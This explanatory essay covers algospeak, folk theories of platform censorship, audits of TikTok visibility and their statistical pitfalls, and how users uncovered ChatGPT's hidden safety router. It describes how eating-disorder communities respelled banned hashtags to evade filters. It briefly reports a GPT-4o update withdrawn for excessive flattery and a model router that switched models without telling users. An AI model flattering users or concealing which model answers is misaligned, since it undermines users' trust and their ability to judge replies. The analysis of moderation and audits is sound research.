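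Creators disguised words where they thought the software would detect them. Most believed that TikTok checked text more closely than speech, so they changed words in captions and hashtags but said the ordinary words aloud. A pole dancer lost the whole soundtrack of a video after naming a sex toy, and concluded that TikTok checked speech too. A sex educator who believed the same whispered words like "vulva".

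One creator estimated that algospeak worked about 90% of the time, but most harmless posts get through a filter without any disguise.

Five creators said their audiences found coded substitutes funny, but six were frustrated at having to use them. A sex educator complained of spending more time dodging "this little community guidelines bot" than making helpful videos, and another creator called algospeak a "double-edged sword". One of the few creators who doubted that TikTok shadowbanned anyone thought algospeak might be a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

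Odd spelling can also make serious information look less reliable. Kathryn Cross, who founded a company that stores umbilical cord blood, told Lorenz that misspelled words in her captions seemed unprofessional, especially in medical content. If the nurse with the breast-check video disguises the word "breast", the video may get past a word list, but viewers may trust it less and people who search for the ordinary word may not find it.

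Fear of censorship is only one reason people use algospeak. Calhoun and Fawcett compare its effect to that of an avoidance register, a way of speaking that some societies require around certain relatives or taboo subjects. They found that people used algospeak most often for words about race, gender and sexuality. But TikTok users copy one another's jokes and formats, and the habit spread to posts that ran little risk of censorship, where people used it to show wit, comment on society or signal a political position.

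Calhoun told Yates that people from all backgrounds censor their own words, but that those who expressed the most fear of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. She also noted that TikTok publishes no statistics on which groups lose the most posts.

People also avoid words related to the ones they suspect are filtered. *Among the New Words*, a column in the journal *American Speech*, describes people who avoid any mention of violence, race, mental health or politics "just in case". The streaming site Twitch treats "cracker" as a slur, and a community manager told Lorenz that people there had to say "saltines" when they meant the biscuits.

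### Harmful groups use the same methods

These methods can also hide harmful messages. Some communities on Instagram promote eating disorders as a way of life. Instagram blocked searches for several of their hashtags and put warnings on others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) analyzed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had respelled the restricted tags and that the respellings became more complex over time. Participation and support were 15% to 30% higher in the communities that used the respelled tags.

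The posts under those tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the larger community, according to Georgia Tech's own summary, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016). A follow-up study of more than two million posts, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), found that respelling became more frequent as well as more extreme. Newcomers drove the change by adopting the most unusual spellings, and posts with such spellings received more likes. A slight change would have been enough to evade an exact-match filter, so these users were probably also showing one another that they belonged, as lesbian creators did with "le dollar bean".

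The data are consistent with the claim in Georgia Tech's headline that banning words makes the problem worse, but they don't establish it. People who lost interest when the original tags disappeared would not have posted under the new ones. The new tags would then attract the most committed members, and would look more active and more troubled even if the ban had helped some of the others. Measuring the ban's effect would require knowing what all the original users did afterwards, including those who left.

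The researchers proposed that Instagram keep the tags searchable but show links to help organisations first, or suggest recovery-related terms in the search box. These proposals were untested, but they have a clear advantage over a block: people can search for the ordinary word without having to learn a disguised one, so they still see the offer of help.

Opponents of vaccination adopted coded wording during the pandemic. Lorenz reports that anti-vaccine groups on Facebook renamed themselves "dance party" or "dinner party" in 2021, and that influencers on Instagram called vaccinated people "swimmers". Rachel Moran and Joseph Schafer, who are part of a University of Washington team that studies how these advocates get around moderation, discussed the subject on Community Signal, a podcast for online community managers. *Folk Theories of Avoiding Content Moderation* (2022), by Moran and colleagues,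 is about vaccine-opposed influencers on Instagram. Other researchers also use the term "folk theories" for the beliefs of marginalised creators.

Some of these anti-vaccine influencers used Instagram's own "Let's Get Vaccinated" stickers instead of disguising their wording. *Why are anti-vaccine influencers on Instagram using the “Let’s Get Vaccinated” stickers?* (Carter, 2022), published by the advocacy group Media Matters, reports that some claimed the stickers helped them avoid moderation. As with "fake body", users assume that the software takes labels into account, so they supply a misleading one.

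A platform cannot treat a disguised word as evidence of bad intent. Penalising every respelling would hit sex educators and lesbian creators, many of whom started to respell words because the filter had wrongly acted on the ordinary ones. But the platform cannot ignore respellings either, because people who promote eating disorders also use them. It has to judge what the post says with the ordinary words restored, and creators already complain that the filters judge ordinary words badly.

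### A count of altered words in Chinese videos

Zhao's study measures how often creators alter their words, using a sample that was not selected for altered wording. It examines movie recaps, short videos in which a narrator retells a film. These contain a lot of text and violence, and the narrator usually says the ordinary word while the caption shows the altered one.

The sample consists of 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of the channels also operated on Douyin, where they posted the same content and had more followers. Zhao infers that the creators mostly wrote their captions for Chinese platforms and posted the same files abroad. If so, YouTube viewers are reading words disguised from a filter that YouTube may not have, and the strictest platform a creator uses can influence what people see on the others.

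Software read the captions off the screen, and GPT-4o looked for Chinese words in which Latin letters had replaced one or more characters. In a recap of *The Hobbit*, for example, the caption replaced the second character of the word for "elf", pronounced "ling", with the letter L. Zhao checked the model's suggestions by hand and kept 2,067 altered terms. The list leaves out emoji, split words and nicknames such as "Uncle Hat" for the police, so it understates the extent of algospeak.

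Even by this narrow measure, 79.83% of channels and 15.14% of videos had altered words. For each topic, Zhao divided altered uses of the listed words by their total uses.

| Topic | Altered uses | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.51% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.25% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.47% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.23% |
| Superlatives and rankings | 10,082 | 1.79% |

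Most creators altered some words, but the ordinary word remained far more common. Even in the topic of killing, it appeared about 19 times out of 20. Rates varied widely between channels, with some altering nothing and about 30% altering more than a tenth of their uses of the listed words.

Superlatives such as "first" are the oddest group of words that film narrators disguised. Chinese advertising law prohibits absolute claims such as "the best", and platforms have written the ban into their rules for merchants, but the narrators were usually not selling anything. Some seem to have applied the advertising rule to their film narration.

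The list contained hardly any terms about politics or LGBTQ subjects. Zhao attributes this to creators avoiding these subjects altogether because they expect severe censorship. That is plausible, although the films chosen for a popular recap channel may also give a narrator few reasons to mention Chinese politics.

To find out what creators might be worried about, Zhao used Cizhua and Check51, two commercial detectors that creators use to check a text for risky terms before posting it. Zhao restored the ordinary words in the captions, drew a random 5% sample and ran it through both. At least one detector flagged 61 (35.7%) of the 171 words in the sample that creators had altered. Most of the terms the detectors flagged were ones that creators had left unaltered, which drew 947 flags from Cizhua and 3,116 from Check51.

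The detectors also gave conflicting reasons. Cizhua classified "killer" under politics, religion and other threats to social stability, while Check51 warned that it might violate advertising law. People who consulted different tools could form different theories about the same word.

The detectors are a proxy for what creators may believe, and neither is Douyin's own filter. Douyin might penalise some of the 110 words that both tools missed and allow most of those they flagged. Zhao points out that the tools' makers have an incentive to exaggerate, because warnings make the product look useful. The comparison therefore cannot show how many of the alterations were necessary, although it does show that creators were not simply following these two tools' advice.

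Douyin says much of the practice is unnecessary. People commonly write *mi* ("rice") in place of "money", for example, but Liang Li, a vice president of the company, said terms like this were "just rumors being spread around". He blamed unofficial guides that list supposedly sensitive words, and said the restrictions applied only to e-commerce, not to ordinary users. Li is in a position to know, but he also has an interest in making the rules sound lenient, and checking his claim would require an audit.

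Zhao interprets the continued use of such words as a sign that creators do not trust the company. Li's own explanation was that many people had not heard the denial. A company can inform those people by repeating the denial, but repetition will not persuade people who think it is lying. Captions alone do not show which group a creator belongs to.

Zhao also expected creators with money at stake to be more careful. Some read out advertisements in their own videos and could lose the advertising deal if the platform ruled against them. To test this expectation, Zhao compared alteration rates in videos with and without such advertisements. The regression covered 142,036 videos from 70 channels, with a separate baseline for each channel and controls for caption length, followers and likes.

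Zhao instead found that creators altered the listed terms less often in videos with an advertisement. The alteration rate was 1.26 percentage points lower across all the terms and 3.11 points lower across the 189 terms that creators altered most often. Both differences were statistically significant. The number of followers or likes made no detectable difference, and channels did not clearly change their habits after their first advertisement.

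Videos with advertisements had fewer altered words about the police (1.33% against 3.33%) but more altered superlatives (3.02% against 2.21%) than other videos that the same channels posted on the same day. The higher rate for superlatives makes sense, because advertising law applies to sponsored messages and the captions that Zhao analysed included those messages. Zhao has no explanation for the lower rates in other topics. Only 498 videos contained an advertisement, and creators chose which ones, so the lower rates may reflect some other difference between the videos.

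Zhao argues that algospeak depends on what users believe about moderation rather than on what platforms actually moderate. The study did not measure either directly, but it does show that creators disagree about which words to alter, that they apply a rule for merchants to storytelling, and that a public denial has not ended the practice. These findings are what we would expect if creators were guessing.

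### Into everyday speech

Some substitutes have moved beyond the platforms where people first used them. Calhoun told Yates that many disappear as quickly as other TikTok trends, but that "unalive" was easy to find on Twitter by 2024. In *We are going to kill "unalive"*, Dash (2026) reports hearing people say the word aloud, where no algorithm filters what they say. In The DePaulia, DePaul University's newspaper, a student describes using such wording in daily conversation out of habit.

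Both writers object that the habit teaches people to censor themselves. The student worries about a generation that "speaks carefully instead of freely", particularly on politics. Dash argues that young people have grown up with platforms choosing their words and may not realise how extreme this is. That may be true of some, but people can also pick up "unalive" as slang without thinking about censorship. Dash accepts that some people use softer words to gain distance from painful subjects, and does not object to content warnings or familiar abbreviations.

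A more concrete objection is that coded wording can defeat filters people choose for themselves. Someone who has lost a relative may set an app to hide posts that mention death. If everyone writes "unalive" or invents a new spelling each month, the posts will get past a filter whose rules the user can see and wants to work. The people harmed are often those the softer word was supposed to spare.

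Dash also suggests that AI models trained on this text may know little about subjects that platforms discourage, such as genocide. This is less convincing, because the models also learn from books, news reports and court records, which use the ordinary words. Zhao's use of GPT-4o also shows that a model can often work out the ordinary word from the disguised one.

Dash concedes that people may only be assuming that a platform will punish the ordinary word, and that "no one is actually willing to find out". Dash wants people to say what they mean, and admits that this will take courage and perhaps some sacrifice. Creators who live on views could lose income if the platform does punish the word, while a person who says "died" to a friend risks nothing. Zhao instead asks platforms to explain their rules more clearly and make fewer mistakes, so that creators have less reason to guess.

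## Audits that test whether users' theories are right

Creators disagree about which words TikTok and Douyin penalise. Zhao's comparison with two commercial detectors could not show which creators are right, because neither detector is a platform's own filter, whereas an audit tests the platform itself.

The difficulty of an audit depends on how the platform hides posts. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) repeats Risius and Blasiak's list of shadowbans: a platform can make a post invisible to everyone but its author, drop it from search results, leave it out of search suggestions, or show it to fewer people. Anyone with a second account can check whether a post is visible and turns up in a search. Detecting that a post was shown to fewer people is harder, because the auditor has to estimate how many would otherwise have seen it.

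Users often make that estimate from their own past figures. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites an American survey of how people decided they had been shadowbanned. The most common sign was a drop in engagement (44%), followed by a check from another account (42%).

### Ways of testing from outside

The simplest test for a penalised word is to post the same video twice, once with the word and once without. Accelerate Change, a non-profit media lab, tried a version of this on TikTok before the 2022 US midterm elections. Gizmodo reported that influencers made 20 paired videos. In one version they said terms such as "mid-terms" aloud, and in the other they showed them on a handwritten sign. The videos with signs got three times as many views. The lab's president, Peter Murray, concluded that TikTok was suppressing more than 65% of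 the views of voting videos.

TikTok objected that the influencers had posted the two versions at different times and on different days. Murray replied that his team had randomised the posting. Randomising evens out such differences over many pairs, but it may not over 20. One influencer also deleted a spoken version by mistake after about 15,000 views and reposted it.

More seriously, both versions contained the election terms, so the test compared saying them with showing them on signs. Viewers may have stayed longer when there was a sign to read. Murray's explanation also holds only if TikTok's software penalises spoken words more than written ones, and most of the creators in Klug, Steen and Yurechko's study believed the opposite.

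Total views are also a poor measure. The paired videos had 370,000 views between them, so one popular video could account for most of the gap between versions. It is safer to count the pairs in which the sign version got more views. If the wording made no difference, that would happen in about half the pairs, and the chance of it happening in 15 or more of 20 pairs would be about 2%.

A large, well-randomised set of pairs can rule out a strong penalty on the tested word for those accounts at that time, but it cannot detect a penalty on the whole account, because that would affect both versions equally.

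Auditors look for penalties on accounts by following a panel of accounts and comparing groups within it. They can track real creators or run sock puppets, which are automated accounts that imitate users and record what the platform shows them. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, explains that sock puppets can reveal the platform's baseline because no real person's activity affects what they see. Sock puppets would be well suited to testing whether Douyin keeps queer videos away from straight users, a question the interviews left open.

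However, platforms try to remove such accounts. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), TikTok banned 5 of the researchers' bots towards the end of the audit, and the researchers found 15 more banned afterwards. In Italy, TikTok banned bots so quickly that they could not run the audit. They suspected a faulty proxy setup, which made some bots appear to be in the wrong country. They recommend checking every account after an audit, since a bot that the platform has quietly restricted will give misleading results.

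A panel can rule out large differences between groups, but only if the groups are otherwise similar. Schneier (2024), in *TikTok Editorial Analysis*, posted the Network Contagion Research Institute's conclusion that there is "a strong possibility" that TikTok promotes or suppresses content to suit the Chinese government. The institute compared the number of posts under 60 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. Ibrahim and Girmay object that it did not adjust for the platforms' ages, the countries where they operate or the people who use them. Other critics responded with placebo hashtags, on subjects that TikTok would have no reason to suppress even if the theory were right. If those are just as scarce on TikTok, a difference between the platforms' users is a better explanation than censorship.

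Filters on private messages are easier to test because the sender sees at once whether a message went through. The tester still needs a control, such as a harmless word sent from the same account in the same way. If the harmless word fails too, the messaging system may be broken. If it goes through and the suspect word repeatedly doesn't, a filter is the likely cause. This test can also rule out a ban on a particular word for the accounts involved.

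Leaked documents can show what a company told its staff to do, which view counts cannot, but they do not prove that moderators followed the instructions or that the instructions are still in force. A rule may also exist even if it does not appear in a leak.

### The TikTok audit of July 2026

Ibrahim and Girmay audited TikTok to find out whether it shows political videos to fewer people because of the side the videos take. They chose 67 accounts with between about 2,500 and 22 million followers, and sorted them by their public position on US immigration enforcement (ICE), Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. From 3 to 28 April 2026, a program recorded each video's public counts of views, likes, comments, shares and saves every hour, collecting 556,946 records of 2,753 videos.

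The researchers used votes from three language models to identify 940 videos about the chosen topics. They assigned each video the stance of its account rather than using the models to classify it. They measured reach as views per 1,000 followers because creators can see and use that figure themselves.

The researchers first compared the two sides by treating each hourly record as if it were a separate observation. This gave a p-value of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ for Israel and Palestine, and an even smaller one for Trump. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two sides did not really differ, so the results looked like overwhelming evidence of suppression. The researchers then reduced each account to a single figure, the median of its videos' peak reach, and compared accounts. The p-values rose to 0.81 for Israel and Palestine, 0.71 for Trump and 0.93 for ICE, which means that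 gaps of this size would be common even if the two sides did not differ.

In an invented example, four creators each post one video. The two who support a policy get 500 and 700 views per 1,000 followers, and the two who oppose it get 400 and 600, so the supporters' average is 100 higher. But four of the six possible ways to label two of the creators as supporters give a gap of at least 100 in one direction or the other, so the gap is no evidence of unequal treatment.

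Suppose a program records the four videos every hour for 100 hours, after their counts have stopped changing. The 400 records have the same averages as before. In a standard test that treats each record as a separate video, the gap is ten times its standard error, and the probability of a gap that large arising by chance is less than one in a billion billion. But 396 of the records are copies that add no information about how the platform treats supporters and opponents. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication.

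In the real data, the correlation between records of the same video was 0.98. The design effect is a standard estimate of how much such repetition inflates a sample. Its formula is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of records per video and ρ is the correlation. With about 184 records for each on-topic video, the design effect was about 180. The 173,050 on-topic records therefore contained about as much information as 960 independent ones, or roughly one per video. The videos about Trump came from only 31 accounts, and those about Israel and Palestine came from only 25.

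Ibrahim and Girmay also checked how often each method raises a false alarm. They shuffled the political labels among the accounts 3,000 times, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. A sound test should report a significant gap in about 5% of such trials. The account-level test did so in 4%, and the pooled test in 95%. They point to a published audit that made the same mistake as the pooled test, treating 318 TikTok videos from May 2021 as independent without grouping them by account.

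Pooling affected the size of the estimated gap as well as its apparent certainty. The researchers measured size with Cliff's delta, which considers every possible pair of accounts with one from each side. Delta is the share of pairs in which the first side has the higher reach minus the share in which the second side does, so zero means that neither side tends to have higher reach. For Trump, delta was 0.40 when they compared videos but only 0.08 when they compared accounts. Some accounts supplied a single video on a topic and one supplied 164, so a comparison of videos mostly reflects the busiest accounts.

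The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their politics, a problem known as confounding. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one, but on this topic an account's follower count had almost no bearing on how many views it got. An account with 3.6 times the followers and the same number of views gets only 28% as many views per follower, which its owner could easily mistake for a penalty.

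Pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic and pro-Israeli accounts hardly ever did, so a gap between them could reflect the audience for Arabic videos. The researchers repeated the comparison with only English videos and again found no significant gap, but this test could not detect a penalty on Arabic. The program had also first recorded pro-Israeli videos a median of 128 hours after posting, compared with less than an hour for pro-Palestinian ones. The researchers still found no gap when they compared only videos first recorded within a day of posting.

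The audit can't rule out fairly large effects. At 95% confidence, delta could be as high as 0.49 for Trump and 0.51 for Israel and Palestine, which would mean that the pro-Trump or pro-Israeli account had the higher reach in about three of every four pairs. By a common rule of thumb, 0.33 is a medium effect and 0.47 a large one, so the results don't rule out "moderate-to-large" suppression, as the paper claims they do. If the true delta were 0.5, the test would have missed it about a third of the time. The ICE sample is too small to use, with 11 accounts and 21 videos.

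A second analysis compared individual videos after adjusting for followers and age. Pro-Trump videos had an estimated 2.3 times as many views as anti-Trump ones, but the margin of error ran from slightly fewer to six times as many, so the difference was not statistically significant. Ibrahim and Girmay say that, if anything, it favours the pro-Trump side rather than working against the other. But a comparison between two sides cannot distinguish a boost for one from a penalty on the other. These figures would be compatible with a hidden penalty that halved the views of every anti-Trump video.

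The one clear difference the researchers found was that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos drew more likes, shares and saves per view, which they attribute to a more engaged audience. That explanation is plausible, and the result shows that the method can detect a strong effect with this many accounts. But the result is weaker evidence against suppression, as the researchers partly concede. If TikTok withheld a video from strangers and showed it mainly to the creator's followers, engagement per view would also rise, because those viewers would be unusually keen.

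### TikTok's failures in January 2026

A few months before the audit, TikTok users in the United States became convinced that the app was censoring them. In a filing with California's attorney general, TikTok USDS Joint Venture (2026) states that it became the platform's provider on 22 January. Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts* (2026) reports that TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, kept a 19.9% stake, while the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took 15% each. Larry Ellison, who runs Oracle, is an ally of President Trump.

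Two days later, on Saturday 24 January, a federal agent killed a protester, Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis, and many people posted about it. Early on Sunday, uploads began to fail and new videos showed zero views. California state senator Scott Wiener posted a video condemning ICE that got no views. He then uploaded it again with ice-cube emoji in place of "ICE" and got about 300 views, according to IBTimes UK's *TikTok Probes 'Epstein' Block in DMs* (2026). His two uploads work as a paired test, but there was only one pair, and the second upload may have done better because the service was recovering.

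On Monday the company blamed a power failure at a US data centre. It later added that the zeros were a display error and that the real figures were safe. Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the problems were purely technical. Over the five days from the change of ownership, people deleted the app at more than twice the usual rate, but daily users still rose by 2%.

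Also on Monday, users found that they could not send the word "Epstein", as in the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, in private messages. They saw a notice that the message might break TikTok's guidelines. When NPR tried sending the word, it worked for some users and not for others (Allyn, 2026, *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages*). TikTok said it had no rule against the name and was investigating.

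The technology site The Verge ran the test with a control. According to The Daily Dot's *Gavin Newsom vows to investigate TikTok censoring Trump-critical posts*, TikTok blocked many single-word messages, including "test". The Express Tribune's *Is TikTok DM blocking word Epstein in US?* (2026) adds that "Epstein" went through as part of a longer sentence. These results are strong evidence against a ban on the name, and they may explain why NPR got mixed results. They don't explain why the app cited its guidelines, but part of the moderation system may also have malfunctioned.

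That Monday, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review of whether TikTok was breaking state law by censoring content critical of Trump. His office said it had "independently confirmed instances" of suppression but did not elaborate, according to The Standard's *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing content critical of Trump*. The only test the office described to the press was an attempt to send "Epstein" in a message. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California announced investigation into TikTok over alleged censorship* (2026) listed the review as "under deliberation" at the end of January, and California does not appear to have published a finding since.

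Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven colleagues then examined more than 100,000 public videos for Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026). If TikTok had targeted political content, posts about politics should have fallen further than others or recovered later. The researchers counted posts containing "ice", "alex pretti", "renee good" (the name of another person killed by an ICE agent), "trump" and "epstein", along with posts containing "recipe" and "oscar". The counts for all these terms dropped to almost zero on 25 January. Posts about ICE and the two killings recovered about a day later. Total views followed the same pattern.

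These findings confirm that uploads and view counts failed, and they fit the company's account of an outage. They don't support the claim that TikTok blocked political posts on a large scale. Brown (2026), in *TikTok Users Say They're Being Censored After New Owners Were Announced*, notes that the National Football League's videos also showed zero views. She suggests that people who expected censorship noticed the zeros and spoke up, while someone whose make-up tutorial failed had less reason to complain. Users also observed that accounts outside the United States worked normally, but a fault at an American data centre would explain that just as well as censorship by the new American owners.

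The analysis could not detect the removal or demotion of a small number of posts. It also counted posts by keyword, whichever side they took, so it could have missed a penalty on anti-Trump posts if pro-Trump posts had increased to replace them. The researchers had no access to private messages. They also could not see anyone's For You feed, the videos TikTok recommends to each user, so they could not directly test the complaint that these feeds had become less political. TikTok told NPR that it had not changed its algorithm. In Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026), Guinaudeau says outsiders cannot verify such statements.

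### Cases where users were right

Some platforms filter by word, at least in search. Tumblr returned no results for a tag that users applied to pornography, and Instagram blocked searches for several eating-disorder hashtags. *Censorship Chokepoints* cites research by Ryan and colleagues, who found that TikTok suppressed LGBTQ+ hashtags in more than eight languages, as well as search results for particular hashtags during political events such as the George Floyd protests. Creators had good grounds to believe that using such a hashtag would reduce their audience. These findings do not show that TikTok also demoted videos for using the same words in a caption.

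The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that TikTok had penalised videos the charity had made to expose misinformation, but its explanation for the penalties is a theory. *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* infers that the system reacted to keywords or themes in the videos without accounting for their purpose.

Leaks have confirmed some of users' most unflattering suspicions. The BBC's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) describes leaked documents from 2019 in which TikTok told moderators to suppress videos by people who looked ugly or poor, or who were disabled or LGBTQ+. TikTok said this was a "blunt" measure against bullying that it had already dropped. In 2023 the company admitted that staff could use a "heating" button to make chosen videos go viral. Alex Pearlman, a comedian with millions of followers, reasons that there must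 be a "cooler" button too. TikTok's published guidelines already say it may limit a video's distribution.

Meta openly limited the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025, so an Instagram user who thought political posts reached fewer people was probably right at the time, but the same belief could be out of date a year later. Some users who suspected that ChatGPT was silently switching models were also right, as OpenAI confirmed.

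Twitter has had the most thorough audits, because outsiders could check whether an account had disappeared from search or whether its replies were hidden. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2021) examined more than 2.5 million profiles. Twitter had sometimes attributed these restrictions to bugs. Bugs should have affected accounts more or less at random, but restricted accounts tended to cluster among people who interacted with one another, so the researchers judged bugs an unlikely explanation. Ibrahim and Girmay cite this study for the view that much of the public evidence for shadowbans does not hold up under careful measurement, but the study also counts against Twitter's denial.

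In *Silenced on social media*, Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023) repeatedly tested about 25,000 American Twitter accounts for shadowbans. Shadowbans were rare, but more likely for accounts that behaved like bots. Twitter was also more likely to hide replies from accounts that posted about politics, whether left or right. People on either side who felt restricted could therefore have been right about their own accounts but wrong that Twitter was singling out their side.

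Twitter's ranking did favour one side in a different sense. Huszár and colleagues (2022) compared users whom Twitter had randomly excluded from its ranking algorithm with everyone else, and estimated that the algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries. They found no significant link between an individual politician's party and amplification. This comparison is much stronger than any outside panel because Twitter assigned the feeds at random, but only the platform can run such an experiment. Platforms do run them on hidden filtering. For example, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor.

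### What platforms deny

In the BBC's report, a YouTube spokesperson said the company "does not have a list of banned or restricted words". Meta and TikTok also denied suppressing posts this way. All three said they remove or suppress posts only for breaking published guidelines, and that they always notify the user.

Creators mainly worry that certain words will get their posts demoted, and this can happen even when a platform truthfully denies keeping a list of such words. A trained classifier has no list, but a single word can raise a post's score enough to get it demoted. Murray made a similar complaint in 2022, when TikTok said it had not "moderated" any of his test videos. He called this a dodge, because the ranking algorithm could have held the videos back without TikTok counting it as moderation.

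Cotter (2023), in *"Shadowbanning is not a thing"*, calls the effect of such denials "black box gaslighting". Her case study is a dispute between Instagram and influencers who believed that it was shadowbanning them. Because people assume that a platform knows its own algorithm best, the platform can make users doubt what they have learned from experience and make their criticism seem less credible to others. Users cannot look inside the system to defend themselves. 404 Media similarly describes how confusion over what platforms are doing leaves people unsure of things they have seen for themselves. It also gives an example of a hidden restriction that turned out to be real. In October 2024, the streaming site Twitch admitted that it had temporarily stopped new users in Israel and Palestine from creating accounts.

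The main objection to Cotter's argument is that many users' theories fail when somebody tests them. The BBC report describes one from August 2025, when protesters against immigration raids in Los Angeles called the demonstrations a "music festival" to get their videos past the algorithm. The linguist Adam Aleksic found no evidence that platforms were suppressing news of the protests. The coded videos spread further than ordinary ones because viewers enjoyed being in on the joke and engaged with them more. People then took the videos' success as proof that the censorship was real. A careful paired test could lead to the same mistake of crediting the algorithm with an effect that viewers caused, because changing a word in a post also changes how people react to it.

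Cotter's argument and this objection are compatible if we separate what users observe from how they explain it. Creators really did see zero views in January 2026, and TikTok really did block some users' messages, but the users' explanation failed the test. A company that dismisses the whole complaint gives users reason to distrust its correct explanations too, as Meta may have done over Palestinian content. The BBC and Human Rights Watch each found that Facebook and Instagram had systematically restricted such content after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. Meta admitted to "mistakes" but denied deliberately suppressing anyone. Users could establish that their posts had lost reach, but they could hardly establish whether anyone at Meta had intended it.

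Guinaudeau and colleagues warn that false accusations can also do harm, by creating a "Suspect's Dividend". If people will accuse a platform of political favouritism whatever it does, it has less to lose by practising it. They still agree with users that platforms should be more open, and ask TikTok and others to let outside researchers study their recommendation systems. Ibrahim and Girmay similarly ask for data that would let researchers compare accounts of the same size, language and region, and ideally for records of which videos the platform showed to whom.

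## Users' reports of hidden filters in chatbots and companion apps

Chatbot users can look for signs of filtering in the replies themselves, whereas a creator who suspects a platform of demoting their posts has little evidence besides a view count. Regular users know how their chatbot normally writes, so they notice if it turns stiff, drops a running joke or begins to suggest helplines. A filter can cause any of these changes, but so can a model update or something the user wrote earlier in the conversation.

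Repeating the request is easy, but the result can be misleading. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a full answer one time and a refusal the next, even if no rule has changed. Automatic routing between models adds more variation, often for reasons unrelated to safety. ChatGPT began using such routing when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and the company soon had to fix bugs in it. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose laboratory studies these routers, told Fortune (2025) that he believed, but could not confirm, that GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of the same query to different models.

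Users can also ask a chatbot about its own rules, which they can't do with a feed. The answer may sound authoritative, but the model produces it from its training and any text the company has added to the conversation. If a separate classifier blocks a message, the model has no record of the decision unless the company supplies one. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that prompts flagged by Anthropic's classifiers never reached Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026.

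A model's answers can depend heavily on notes from the company that made it. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes the standing instructions for a later model, Claude Opus 5, which include a notice that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. According to the instructions, Claude knows of these events "only from this notice". Without it, the model could easily have told a user that no suspension had happened. A model's account of its own filter may be correct, but users need another source to check it.

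### How users found ChatGPT's safety router

The best-documented case began with GPT-4o, a model that many people were fond of. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. In August, the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back after users protested.

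On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. This would happen whichever model the user had selected, for example when the system detected signs of acute distress. OpenAI said it was doing this because reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently. It did not say in the announcement whether users would see when the model switched.

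Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o or GPT-5 complained that some replies came from a different, more cautious model. On 27 September a user published evidence on X, taken from technical data that accompanied ChatGPT's replies. The next day Lex (2025) published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a review of 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. For some messages, the data listed the responding model as "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented, and showed that an automatic switcher had selected it. This is much better evidence than a change in tone because it comes from the service rather than from a user's impression of the reply.

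Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed the router in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. (Wu, who uses Coordinated Universal Time, dates the post to the 27th.) Turley wrote that OpenAI had begun testing a safety routing system that might switch conversations touching on "sensitive and emotional topics" to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such subjects. He said that the system routed each message separately, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

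That last assurance may not help users identify the model that wrote a suspicious reply. If ChatGPT routes each message separately, a different model may answer the question "Which model are you?" Lex also reports that a question about the difference between the chatbot's persona and the underlying language model triggered a switch, so asking about the model may itself change which model answers.

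### What users got right and what they added

Users were right about the main facts. ChatGPT was answering some messages with a model they had not chosen, without notifying them. Nield adds in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn the routing off. Users were also right that the routing covered more than acute distress, since Turley's description was broader than the example in the September announcement.

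Lex went further and concluded that any message with emotional or persona-related content would trigger the router. The data do not support such a broad claim, because Lex classified only messages that had caused a switch. These can show that ChatGPT rerouted some harmless messages, but not how many similar ones it left alone. The tests also came from one user, who had named the chatbot "Nexus" and often addressed it by that name.

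The most persuasive evidence in the review is a pair of requests to condense an earlier reply. The plain request stayed with GPT-5, while the one that opened with praise and called the chatbot Nexus went to the safety model. But the praise and the name were added together, so their effects can't be separated, and the earlier conversation may also have affected the routing. Lex reports only one message of each kind. If ChatGPT switched half of all messages at random, one pair in four would give this result. A better test would change one element at a time and repeat each version in new conversations.

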